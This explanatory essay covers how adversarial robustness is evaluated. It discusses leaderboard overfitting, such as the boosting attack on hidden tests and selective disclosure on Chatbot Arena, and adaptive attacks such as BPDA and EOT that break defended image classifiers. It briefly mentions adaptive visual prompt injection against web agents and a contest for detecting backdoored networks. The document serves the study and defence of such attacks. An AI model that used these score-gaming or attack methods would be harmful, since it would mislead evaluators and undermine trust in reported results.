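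The contest limited each attack to an average of fewer than 100 gradient computations and fewer than 200 predictions per image. This made the comparison fair, but it also rewarded attacks for giving up on difficult images. S3L estimated that about half of the images were easy to attack, 40% were nearly impossible and the remaining 10% decided the ranking. The team therefore used a few steps to identify the nearly impossible images and stopped attacking them. The winning team also skipped difficult images. This makes sense when computation is limited, but an evaluator who wants a tight upper bound on robust accuracy should instead spend extra computation on the images the model still classifies correctly.

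The results also show how much a well-designed search improves on plain PGD. BorderLine reports that plain PGD scored 46.18% on the 15 first-stage models. More varied starting points raised the score to 51.76%, and further changes raised it to 52.40%. Plain PGD therefore overestimated the models' average accuracy by about six points.

Dong and colleagues included only adversarially trained models because these give the same answer every time and have usable gradients, so their results don't show how well the attacks would work against defences that randomise or clean the image. After the contest, they opened a benchmark where people could upload both attacks and defences.

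### The costs

With server-side scoring, the organiser does the computing instead of the developers. In the NIPS 2017 final, running 156 attacks on 50 batches took 7,800 runs, and running 107 defences on all the results took another 834,600. At 100 seconds per run, roughly what the leading defences needed, the organisers' 100 machines would have been busy for almost ten days. If the attacks had been able to query the defences, each attack would have had to run separately against each defence, which would have raised the number of attack runs to 834,600 as well.

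In the Adversarial Vision Challenge, scoring a single submission could require 1,000 queries on each of 200 images for each of five opponents. At 40 milliseconds per query, the model's answers alone take about 11 hours. Amazon contributed cloud computing worth $65,000. This time and expense give organisers a reason to limit submissions, queries and running time, but each limit on the attacks loosens the upper bound that the server reports.

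Developers also have to disclose more than they would in a paper, because an organiser who receives a program or its weights can copy them. The Adversarial Vision Challenge went further and scored only open-source entries in its final. A company that wanted to protect a commercial model could hardly have taken part, so a ranking of this kind leaves out models that people use. Publishing a model during a contest also puts it at a disadvantage, as Tramèr and colleagues' model shows, because attackers can target it while its rivals stay hidden.

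Server-side scoring requires developers to trust the organiser, who may have interests of their own. Two organisers of the NIPS 2017 contest, Kurakin and Goodfellow, also helped develop the baseline that led the first round. That isn't evidence of unfairness, and the published results clearly show that the model later fell from first place. For the 2018 contest, Brendel and colleagues allowed employees of the organising groups to enter but not to win prizes.

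Outsiders can't find the organiser's mistakes, and this drawback is the hardest to reduce. Suppose the server of the invented leaderboard stores colour values from 0 to 255, but the attack code is written for values from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 then allows a change of only about 0.03 of one brightness step, so every model keeps nearly all of its clean accuracy. If the code and images were public, the first team to repeat the test would notice, but when the test is secret, only the organiser can. Even the organiser might miss a mistake that affected only one type of network, because the other scores would look normal.

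Even simple facts about a contest can be hard to establish from outside. Kurakin and colleagues list four possible budgets for the NIPS 2017 attacks, but the iwiwi team's section of the same report describes 13, from 4/256 to 16/256 in steps of 1/256. The team built its attack to produce a separate output for each one.

An organiser can reduce the risk by scoring a well-known public model on the secret test and publishing the result. Doing so would have exposed the colour-scale error at once. Brendel and colleagues planned to rehearse the whole contest with invented participants before it opened and to release the evaluation images with the results. Other researchers could then have used those images and the open-source entries to repeat the final evaluation, but only after the organisers had announced the winners.

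## How repeated submissions leak a hidden test

Scores can leak information about the images and the attack kept on the server, because they depend on both. Suppose a contest asks for the labels of 500 pictures, each of a cat or a dog. A team submits a list of guesses, changes the first label and submits again. The score rises by 0.2 points if the new label is right and falls by 0.2 points if the old one was. By repeating this for each picture, the team learns every label in 501 submissions without training a classifier.

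A team that submits weights can submit two versions of a network, keep the one with the higher score and continue from there, even though it can't see the test images or change its answer to just one of them. Some of the changes it keeps will make the network more robust, and others will only suit the hidden test's 500 images or its attack. Adaptive overfitting is the part of a score that comes from reusing the same test in this way and disappears on new images.

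### The luck of the best submission

A score can be too high even if the team ignores all feedback until the end and then picks its best result. Suppose a team submits 100 networks, each of which would withstand the server's attack on 50% of an unlimited supply of images. On 500 randomly drawn images, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5/500), or 2.2 points. If the networks' errors are independent, luck will raise the highest score by 2.5 standard errors on average, to 55.6%.

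Real submissions tend to fail on the same images, which leaves less room for luck. If ρ is the correlation between two networks' results on an image, the expected excess of the best of k equally good networks is about

$$c_k\,\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where p is the true accuracy, n is the number of images and c_k is the expected maximum of k independent standard normal variables (1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000). With ρ = 1, all the networks get the same score and there is nothing to select.

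Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, measured how similar real models are. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in pairs and counted how often both were right or both wrong. The average was 85% of images, against 62% if the models had made their mistakes independently. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6. With p = 50%, the formula gives these excesses, in percentage points:

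| Equally good networks | 500 images, independent errors | 500 images, ρ = 0.6 | 10,000 images, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 4.6 | 1.6 |

The excess depends far more on the number of images than on the number of submissions. Submitting a hundred times as many networks roughly doubles it, while using 20 times as many images cuts it by more than three quarters.

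### Climbing a leaderboard with random answers

A team that combines its submissions can do much better than one that picks the luckiest. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe a "boosting attack" on a contest with two possible labels per image:

1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%.
3. For each image, submit the label that most of the kept lists give it.

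With 500 images and 100 random lists, about 50 lists survive, and on average they are right on 51.8% of the images. Their errors are independent, so a majority vote combines their small advantages into a final list that scores about 60%, compared with 55.6% for the best single list. With 500 random lists, the final list would score about 71%, but it would still be right on only half of new images.

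The bias from the attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), whereas the bias from picking the best of k submissions grows only with √((log k)/n). Mania and colleagues point out that the attack resembles the common practice of training many models and combining those that did well on the test.

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public score. The attacker didn't need to know which 4,000. The public score rose steadily with the number of submissions, but accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed at chance level.

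Hiding the images wouldn't stop the attack if the contest accepts programs, because a program can compute a pseudo-random label from an image's colour values. For images its developers have never seen, this is equivalent to submitting a random list of labels. The method works for clean accuracy, but an adversarial perturbation would change the colour values and scramble the labels, so a team would need random differences between networks that survive the perturbation.

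### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Blum and Hardt's defence is to return less information. Their algorithm, the Ladder, works as follows, restated here for accuracy instead of error:

1. Choose a step size η, such as 2 points.
2. Score each new submission privately.
3. If its accuracy exceeds the displayed best by more than η, round it to a multiple of η and display it.
4. Otherwise, display the previous best again.

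If the board shows 46% and a submission scores 47.3%, the team sees 46% again and can't tell whether it improved slightly or got much worse. A submission that scores 48.9% changes the display to 48%.

With steps of 2 points, the display can rise at most about 50 times, however many submissions arrive. All the other answers repeat a number the team already had. The proof uses this to count the sequences of answers the team could ever receive, and therefore the models those answers could lead it to submit. There are few enough of them that, with high probability, the hidden images are representative for all of them at once. For a suitable η, the difference between the displayed score and the true accuracy of the best submission so far is at most of order

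$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than √(log k/n). The gap between the two results was still open when they published.

The error bound grows slowly with the number of submissions, k, but it is loose for a test of ordinary size. With 10,000 images, 100 submissions and steps of 5 points, their theorem puts the displayed score within about 15 points of the true score with 95% probability. With 500 images, the margin exceeds 40 points for any step size. The Ladder did far better in their simulation, where the boosting attack gained no more than the best random list would be expected to gain by chance. Only lists that set a new record help the attacker, and 100 random lists contain about five of them.

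A practical version of the Ladder sets its own step size. It displays a new score if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the image-by-image differences between the new submission and the previous best. Applying it to 1,785 submissions from a real contest on predicting photo quality changed the top ten by only a place or two. That contest had shown little overfitting to begin with, so the test shows that the Ladder does no harm without showing that it was needed. A later analysis, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016), reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small.

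The reusable holdout addresses a more general problem, in which an analyst wants an answer to every question and not just the best score so far. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) gives an algorithm called Thresholdout that compares a model's result on public training data with its result on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns the public result, which the analyst could have computed anyway. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden result with random noise added. After it has returned a fixed number of these noisy results, it stops answering.

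If a network withstands the attack on 58% of the public images and 57% of the hidden ones, the server returns 58%. If the hidden figure were only 49%, the server would return roughly 49%, and the team would learn that it had overfitted to the public images. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of overfitted models the method can handle grows only with the square of the number of hidden examples. The Ladder has no such budget to run out, but it doesn't show a team how good its second-best model is.

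### Less overfitting than the theory allows

These results describe the worst case, but Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, provides data on how teams behave in practice. It splits each hidden test into a public part and a private part. Teams see their public score after every submission, while the private score, which decides the contest, appears only at the end. If teams overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

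*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests and found little or no sign of overfitting in most of them. One speech recognition contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public test examples, so √(k/n) was about 2.8, and a single attacker with all those submissions could in principle have pushed the public score to its maximum. But among the top tenth of submissions, private scores were slightly higher than public ones. In another contest, with 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public examples, the top public scores were about one point too high.

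Five of the 34 contests scored by accuracy had larger gaps, but Roelofs and colleagues attribute these to faulty designs. One had 90 public test examples, another had data from only seven people, and a third hadn't split its data at random. The researchers suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for a test that many people will reuse. Robustness tests are often smaller because attacks take so much computation. The final of the Adversarial Vision Challenge was to use 500 images, so the Kaggle results are less reassuring for a contest that small.

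*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same platform, that teams can easily overfit a public leaderboard. Its evidence comes from the contests with the largest gaps between public and private scores, so it can't show what happens in a typical contest.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) followed the original procedures to collect new test images for the most heavily reused image collections, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Existing models were 3 to 15 points less accurate on the new CIFAR-10 images than on the original test set, and 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new ImageNet images. These drops are consistent with a decade of overfitting but don't establish it on their own.

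Overfitting to the old images, a difference in difficulty between the collections, and chance can each cause such a drop. With samples of this size, chance accounts for about one percentage point. To separate the other two causes, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models had more opportunity to adapt to the old test, so overfitting should have made them lose the most, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, an older network fell from 93.0% to 84.9% and the best one from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. Their comparison couldn't detect overfitting that inflated every model's score equally, but such overfitting wouldn't change the ranking.

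*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) reports a newer experiment in which the amount of adaptation is known. The researchers trained 36,000 models and deliberately chose training settings, such as the learning rate, by test score. On CIFAR-10, choosing among 30 configurations this way gave no advantage over choosing on separate validation images in 48% of the runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same configuration. On the three main benchmarks, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs for 20 of 24 combinations of network and benchmark. The ranking stayed essentially the same if every model was treated the same way. But a model tuned on the test has an advantage over one that isn't, and 30 configurations is a modest search.

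Similar evidence comes from a security contest in which teams built detectors for networks with hidden backdoors. The organisers scored submissions on one secret set and kept another in reserve. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) examines submission histories for signs of overfitting and finds that, in those histories, results on the reused set were not significantly better than on the reserve.

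Similarity between models explains part of this. Another explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements over the best previous result and ignore small differences, in effect following the Ladder's rule.

That protection depends on there being one score to improve. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies boards that return several scores per submission, which users can weight as they like. A submission that isn't the best overall may be the best under some weighting, which means many more submissions reveal something new. The test size needed still grows only with log k if the number of scores is fixed, but it grows with √k once the number of scores is proportional to log k. A board that returns clean, FGSM and PGD accuracy has only three scores, but one that returns a separate hidden-test score for each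 of several dozen attacks could need a test that grows with √k.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked copies of four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. Their submissions sent each question to one of two models at random, and the final entry combined the successful submissions by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new records in the overall score, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in 48.5% of trials. This rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard also revealed separate scores for any submission that no earlier one had beaten on every criterion. Most of the attacks used 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development.

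### Private tests and selective disclosure

The Kaggle data include every submission, but on some leaderboards developers can test many models and publish only the best result, so outsiders can't see how much selection took place. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by votes. A user enters a prompt and picks the better of two anonymous models' answers, and a statistical model turns the votes into scores. Users keep entering new prompts, so there is no fixed test to memorise.

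Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many private model variants on Chatbot Arena and could choose which score to publish. They counted 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. The conference version adds that the provider with 27 variants then published one model, which entered the ranking in second place.

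To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. They also simulated testing many variants, but they report the effect inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in a summary and about 50 points for 20 in the main text. They disclose that several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

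Arena replied that the simulation drew scores from a normal distribution whose arbitrary spread determined the result. Its own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Arena also noted that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, and said that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows. An accompanying note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes picking a lucky score, an error that fresh votes correct, from picking a better model, which is the purpose of a benchmark.

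The selection formula suggests that the two sides disagree less about luck than it seems. The intervals for the identical copies were about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, the standard error was about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would gain about 20 points by chance. Arena's figure of 11 points for the best of 50 implies a standard error of about 5 points, which would be expected with four times as many votes. Both gains are far below 100 points.

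Fresh votes remove the lucky part of a score, but they come from the same kind of users, so they can't show whether a variant is better in general or only suits those users' tastes. Singh and colleagues trained models on varying amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions. With 70% Arena data in the training mixture, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge and doesn't represent Arena's leaderboard.

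Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish every score permanently and limit how many private variants each provider can test at a time, for example to three. Arena has adopted neither recommendation. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows providers to test several private variants and reports the results only to the provider. A model that Arena tested before release now carries a "preliminary" score until enough new votes have come in. The new votes help correct scores that were high by luck, but the number of discarded variants remains unknown.

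### Hidden images are a sample, hidden attacks are not

Most of this theory carries over to robustness scores without change, as long as it concerns the images. Fix an attack A, including its random seeds, and give an image 1 if the network withstands the attack and 0 if it doesn't. The measured robust accuracy is then an ordinary average over randomly drawn images, like the scores in Blum and Hardt's theorem. Write S for the hidden images and D for the source they come from. The amount by which a score exceeds the network's robust accuracy has two parts:

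$$M_A^{S}-\mathrm{RA}^{D}=\underbrace{\big(M_A^{S}-M_A^{D}\big)}_{\text{fit to the images}}+\underbrace{\big(M_A^{D}-\mathrm{RA}^{D}\big)}_{\text{failures of the attack}}$$

The Ladder and the reusable holdout limit the first part, but nothing in the theory limits the second, which repeated submissions can increase quickly. Suppose a team submits a network twice, the second time with its logits multiplied by 1,000. If accuracy under the secret attack jumps from 40% to 80%, the team has learned that the attack relies on a loss that saturates, and that scaling the logits defeats it. The 40-point gain from these two submissions is seven times what the best of 100 would gain from luck.

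The Ladder would display the 80%, because a rise of 40 points is far above any sensible step size. The 80% is accurate by the standards of adaptive data analysis, since it correctly predicts how the network will do against the same attack on other images.

A comparable bound for attacks would require the organiser to draw them at random from a defined population, and nobody has defined one. Even a random sample would give a poor estimate if it contained only a handful of attacks. If a network's accuracy varies between attacks with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over four attacks has a standard error of 10 points. The reassuring results from Kaggle and ImageNet don't help here, because those tests involved no attacker.

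### What each precaution prevents

The usual precautions protect the images much better than they protect the attack:

| Precaution | Fitting the hidden images | Fitting the hidden attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the scores | Little effect unless the rounding is very coarse | None, because the gains are too large to hide |
| Limiting submissions | Reduces it | Slows it down, but two submissions may be enough |
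| The Ladder | Keeps it small over many submissions | None |
| Fresh images each round | Removes what teams learned about earlier images | None |
| One final evaluation on new images, same attack | Removes it | None |
| One final evaluation on new images, new attack | Removes it | Exposes it if the new attack searches differently |

Rounding the reported scores is the weakest of these defenses. The boosting attack works as long as the scores are accurate to within 1/√n, which is 4.5 percentage points for 500 images. Kaggle rounded to 0.001 percentage points, and Blum and Hardt calculate that this would offer no protection on any test with fewer than ten billion examples. Rounding to whole percentages wouldn't protect a test of 500 images either, and much coarser rounding would hide real progress.

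A limit on submissions, such as the daily one in the Adversarial Vision Challenge, reduces k, the number of entries. Cutting entries from 100 to ten lowers the expected gain from luck on 500 images from 5.6 points to 3.4, and lowers the boosting attack's gain by about two thirds. The limit has to apply to people rather than accounts, and it works only while the test is new. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) cites the ARC Prize, an abstract puzzle-solving contest whose organisers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting.

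Fresh images solve that problem but make scores from different rounds hard to compare. Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures closely and still got harder images. An organiser should therefore collect all the images at the start, divide them randomly among the rounds, and rerun the previous leaders in each round.

In a single final evaluation, each team names one model in advance and gets no feedback until the ranking is final. This can change the result considerably. In a 2025 contest for AI agents that perform industrial maintenance tasks, several teams beat another by 18 points on the public tasks but would have ranked below it on the hidden ones. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) concludes that organisers should plan a hidden evaluation from the start instead of adding it as a last check.

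Even an unseen final test overstates the winner's score. If 100 equally robust networks with independent errors are tested on 500 new images, the winner will again score about 5.6 points too high, though each team submitted only once. The organiser can correct this by testing the winner once more on images not used in the ranking.

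## Fixed attack suites against attackers who adapt

The defence that won the NIPS 2017 contest passed each image through a denoiser, a network that removes adversarial noise, and averaged 95.3% accuracy against the contest's attacks. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, reduced the accuracy of this kind of defence to 0% on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 4/255, the smallest used in the contest. They ran ordinary PGD on the denoiser and the classifier together, as Uesato and colleagues had done. When they targeted a specific wrong label, the attack always succeeded.

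The contest's 95.3% was still a correct measure of average accuracy on images that other teams had made without access to the submitted defence. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) describes the winning untargeted attack, which generated its images using eight networks, none of them protected by the denoiser. The denoiser's developers had prepared for such attacks by training it on 14 kinds of attack, most of them iterated attacks on several networks at once (*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, 2017). The contest score was a good estimate of accuracy against attackers of this type, but not of robust accuracy.

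Athalye and Carlini call an attacker oblivious if the attacker doesn't know that a defence is in place. They consider robustness to oblivious attackers nearly worthless, because any serious attacker would allow for a possible defence. Even a black-box attacker may know that a system uses a denoiser without knowing the denoiser's parameters.

Athalye and Carlini measured the 0% on the code and weights that the developers had released, not on the contest entry itself, which averaged the logits of four networks, each with its own denoiser. An attacker can still compute the gradient of that average, so the same attack should work on the entry with about four times the computation.

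### What makes an attack adaptive

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the developers have completely specified the defence. The attacker uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. If the developers later change the defence, the attack has to account for the new version.

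The order matters because the best attack differs from model to model. For any model f, some procedure finds an adversarial example for every test image that has one, so on the test set

$$\mathrm{RA}(f)=\min_{A}\,M_A(f)$$

where A ranges over all procedures that stay within the budget. An organiser with a fixed suite chooses A before seeing f, and an adaptive attacker chooses it afterwards. (Trying every allowed picture would work on all models, but nobody could finish the search.)

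An adaptive attack need not be secret, and it need not use the model's parameters:

| Attack | Designed for this model | Unknown to the developers | Uses the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on a RobustBench entry | No | No | Yes |
| A secret version of PGD | No | Yes | Yes |
| Images made in advance on other networks, with a secret method | No | Yes | No |
| PGD with a published trick, chosen to get around one defence's rounding step | Yes | No | Yes |
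| A search that adjusts itself to one defence's answers | Yes | Possibly | No |

The last row describes the attackers in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), who can query a defended web-browsing agent for up to ten rounds but can't look inside it. An attack's strength is a separate property, which depends on how many adversarial examples it finds. A badly designed adaptive attack can find fewer than AutoAttack.

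PGD on the denoiser is a borderline case. It used only one fact about the defence, that the denoiser belongs in the gradient computation. A server that computed gradients through any submitted program would have run the same attack without anyone designing it. In 2017, attackers were limited more by lack of access to the model than by lack of ingenuity.

### Obfuscated gradients

Other defences stop PGD by masking gradients, even when the attacker has full access. This masking can develop by accident during training. Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" when the design of the defence makes it unavoidable. They describe three kinds and a general way to overcome each.

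**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, either because the model contains a step without a useful derivative, such as rounding, or because of numerical errors. Attackers can get around this with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They run the model unchanged to get its output, but compute the gradient as if the troublesome step were a similar, smooth function.

Suppose a model rounds a colour value x to the nearest tenth, giving u, and its margin is 0.45 − u. At x = 0.43, u is 0.4 and the margin is 0.05, so the model is right. A tiny change to x leaves u at 0.4, so the true gradient is zero and PGD can't move. With BPDA, the attacker computes the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. This gives a slope of −1, so raising x should lower the margin. Three steps of 0.01 bring x to 0.46, which the model rounds to 0.5, and the margin falls to −0.05, so the model is now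 wrong.

The same shortcut works for any cleaning step g that returns a picture close to its input. The attacker computes the gradient of the classifier f at the cleaned picture and applies it to the original one:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\;\approx\;\nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker should make the replacement only when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that attacks were far weaker or failed if they also replaced the step when computing the output.

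Thermometer encoding turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000 with ten levels. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a white-box attack with a budget of 0.031. Adversarial images transferred from another network had lowered accuracy to 67%, a sign that the white-box attack wasn't working. BPDA lowered it to 30%, well below the 47% of Mądry and colleagues' network, which has no such encoding. The developers had used their own weak attack for the adversarial training, so it didn't make the network resistant to a stronger one.

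**Stochastic gradients** come from defences that make random choices while classifying. A gradient computed for one random choice may be useless for the next. The remedy, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), is to average the gradient over several random draws r₁, …, rₙ at each step:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x),y\big)$$

One defence resized each ImageNet picture to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels, giving 12,528 combinations. The developers attacked a small fixed set of these, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed a larger attack as computationally impossible. EOT needs only a small sample of the combinations at each step to estimate roughly how to change the picture. It reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong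 ten times out of ten.

**Vanishing and exploding gradients** occur when a defence runs a long chain of computations, such as a search for a cleaned-up picture. The gradient is then a product of many factors. With 1,000 factors of 0.9, the product is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and with 1,000 factors of 1.1 it is too large to store. The attacker can avoid this by searching only among pictures that the cleaning step g leaves unchanged. If h is a function that produces such pictures, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), the attacker can vary z and compute gradients through f(h(z)) without differentiating through g.

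This remedy worked least well against Defense-GAN, an MNIST defence that replaces each digit with the closest one a generator network can draw. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial digits that the generator itself could draw. A perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged, but the real version searches imperfectly and altered them. They then used BPDA, which succeeded on only 45% of the digits.

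Their study covered the nine defences at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. Four examples, each under the threat model its developers had chosen:

| Defence | Test images | Why PGD failed | Developers' strongest test | Adaptive attack |
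|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | CIFAR-10 | Shattered gradients | 50% | 0% |
| Image transformations, best version | ImageNet | Shattered and stochastic gradients | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic gradients | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing gradients | 46% | 9% |

The two defences that didn't obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't lower their reported accuracy.

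One of the seven broken methods, a detector based on distances between an image and its neighbours, failed without an adaptive attack. It missed adversarial examples that an attacker unaware of the detector had made on the undefended classifier, provided the classifier was very confident in the wrong label.

### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

Developers took up the advice to test adaptively. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which came with such a test, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. In most cases, the defended model was no more robust than the same model without the defence.

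The 13 defences were chosen for variety of approach before any were attacked, and every result is reported. The developers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other didn't reply. The sample is therefore fair evidence of how good adaptive tests were at the time, though it doesn't show that every defence published in those years was weak.

Tramèr and colleagues' attacks used only published techniques and were simpler than the developers' own. Most were plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. Tramèr and colleagues found that developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without working out how it should change for the new one. An attack reused this way is a fixed attack, even though it was adaptive when it was designed for the earlier defence.

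Another common fault was a loss that doesn't measure success. Suppose a defence consists of a classifier and a detector, and an attacker has to fool both. Let a be positive when the classifier is wrong, and b positive when the detector misses the attack:

| Candidate image | a | b | a + b | Smaller of a and b | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | −1 | 4 | −1 | No |
| Q | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Yes |

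An attack that maximises a + b selects P and fails, even with more iterations or restarts, whereas one that maximises the smaller of a and b finds Q. A fixed suite can't include the right loss for a detector that nobody has invented yet.

Tramèr and colleagues sort their lessons into six themes, such as including every component of the defence in the attack, concentrating on the one component that matters, and making sure the loss is positive only when the attack succeeds. The first of these applied most widely, to seven of the 13 defences. They conclude that no single strategy would have been enough and that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

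The evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. Tramèr and colleagues didn't try to automate their attacks, and fixed suites find some of the same weaknesses. AutoAttack exposed the weakness of k-winners-take-all, one of the 13 defences, without being tailored to how that defence works.

### A few lines of code against two fixed attacks

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) includes a defence written to demonstrate how little a model needs to defeat a fixed suite of attacks. The paper describes a planned contest in which models must tell birds from bicycles, with a warm-up round of three fixed attacks. Two of them, SPSA and the Boundary Attack, search for small pixel changes without using the model's gradients. SPSA works from the model's output scores, and the Boundary Attack works from its labels alone. The third attack rotates and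 shifts the picture.

The demonstration takes an ordinary classifier and makes two changes:

1. It adds random noise to every picture before classifying it. The border between the labels then moves slightly on every query, and the Boundary Attack can't follow it.
2. It outputs 1 for the winning label and 0 for the other, instead of the scores. A small change to the picture usually leaves these numbers as they were, so SPSA can't tell which direction is better.

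Both pixel attacks fail, although the classifier inside hasn't learned anything. The rotation attack still works because it tries many rotations and shifts and keeps any that fool the model, without needing information about which direction to move in. Neither trick stops this kind of exhaustive search, but it is feasible only when the threat model allows few possible changes.

An adaptive attacker who has read the code could break the defence in a few minutes by averaging over the noise, as in EOT, and computing gradients from the classifier's original scores. RobustBench would reject the defence both because its output is random and because its gradients are zero. RobustBench's rules therefore exclude some defences that an adaptive attacker would break, but only those that rely on tricks the organisers already know about.

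Brown and colleagues proposed leaving each defence open to attack until someone breaks it. Defenders publish their code and weights, and attackers can submit any picture that human judges unanimously agree is a bird or a bicycle. The defence may decline to answer, but a single confident mistake breaks it. To prevent defences from always declining, the rules require them to correctly answer at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. The first defence to survive 90 days wins half of the prize money.

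The plan combines both types of test. Each new defence must first withstand all the adversarial pictures submitted earlier, which is a fixed test, and then attackers design new ones for it. But the outcome is only "broken" or "unbroken", so a model that fails on one picture in a million gets the same verdict as one that fails on every picture. The format therefore can't replace a score. Surviving 90 days also means little if few capable people tried to break the defence, which is why the plan offers attackers small prizes.

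### Why a checklist isn't enough

Guidelines could in principle give developers some of an expert attacker's experience. Carlini and colleagues included a checklist of common evaluation mistakes in their 2019 guidelines, but they warn that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient for a complete evaluation. Working through it without thinking about the particular defence may do harm.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a model is obfuscating its gradients. Three came up in the discussion of FGSM and AutoAttack: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, and a larger perturbation budget doesn't make attacks more successful. The other two are that attacks sometimes fail even with no limit on how much they can change the input, and that random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

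Each of these is a good reason for suspicion, but their absence proves much less, and Athalye and colleagues say the list may not cover every case. Several later studies of random defences still treated finding none of them as evidence that the defences' robustness was real.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise inside a network and learns during adversarial training how much to add. Its developers had reported that it shows none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked both with ten-step PGD at 4/255, using five restarts. For the noisy networks, they repeated the attack with EOT, averaging 25 gradients at each step:

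| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| One noise level per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| One noise level per channel | 82.54% | 60.38% | 42.62% |
| One noise level per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |

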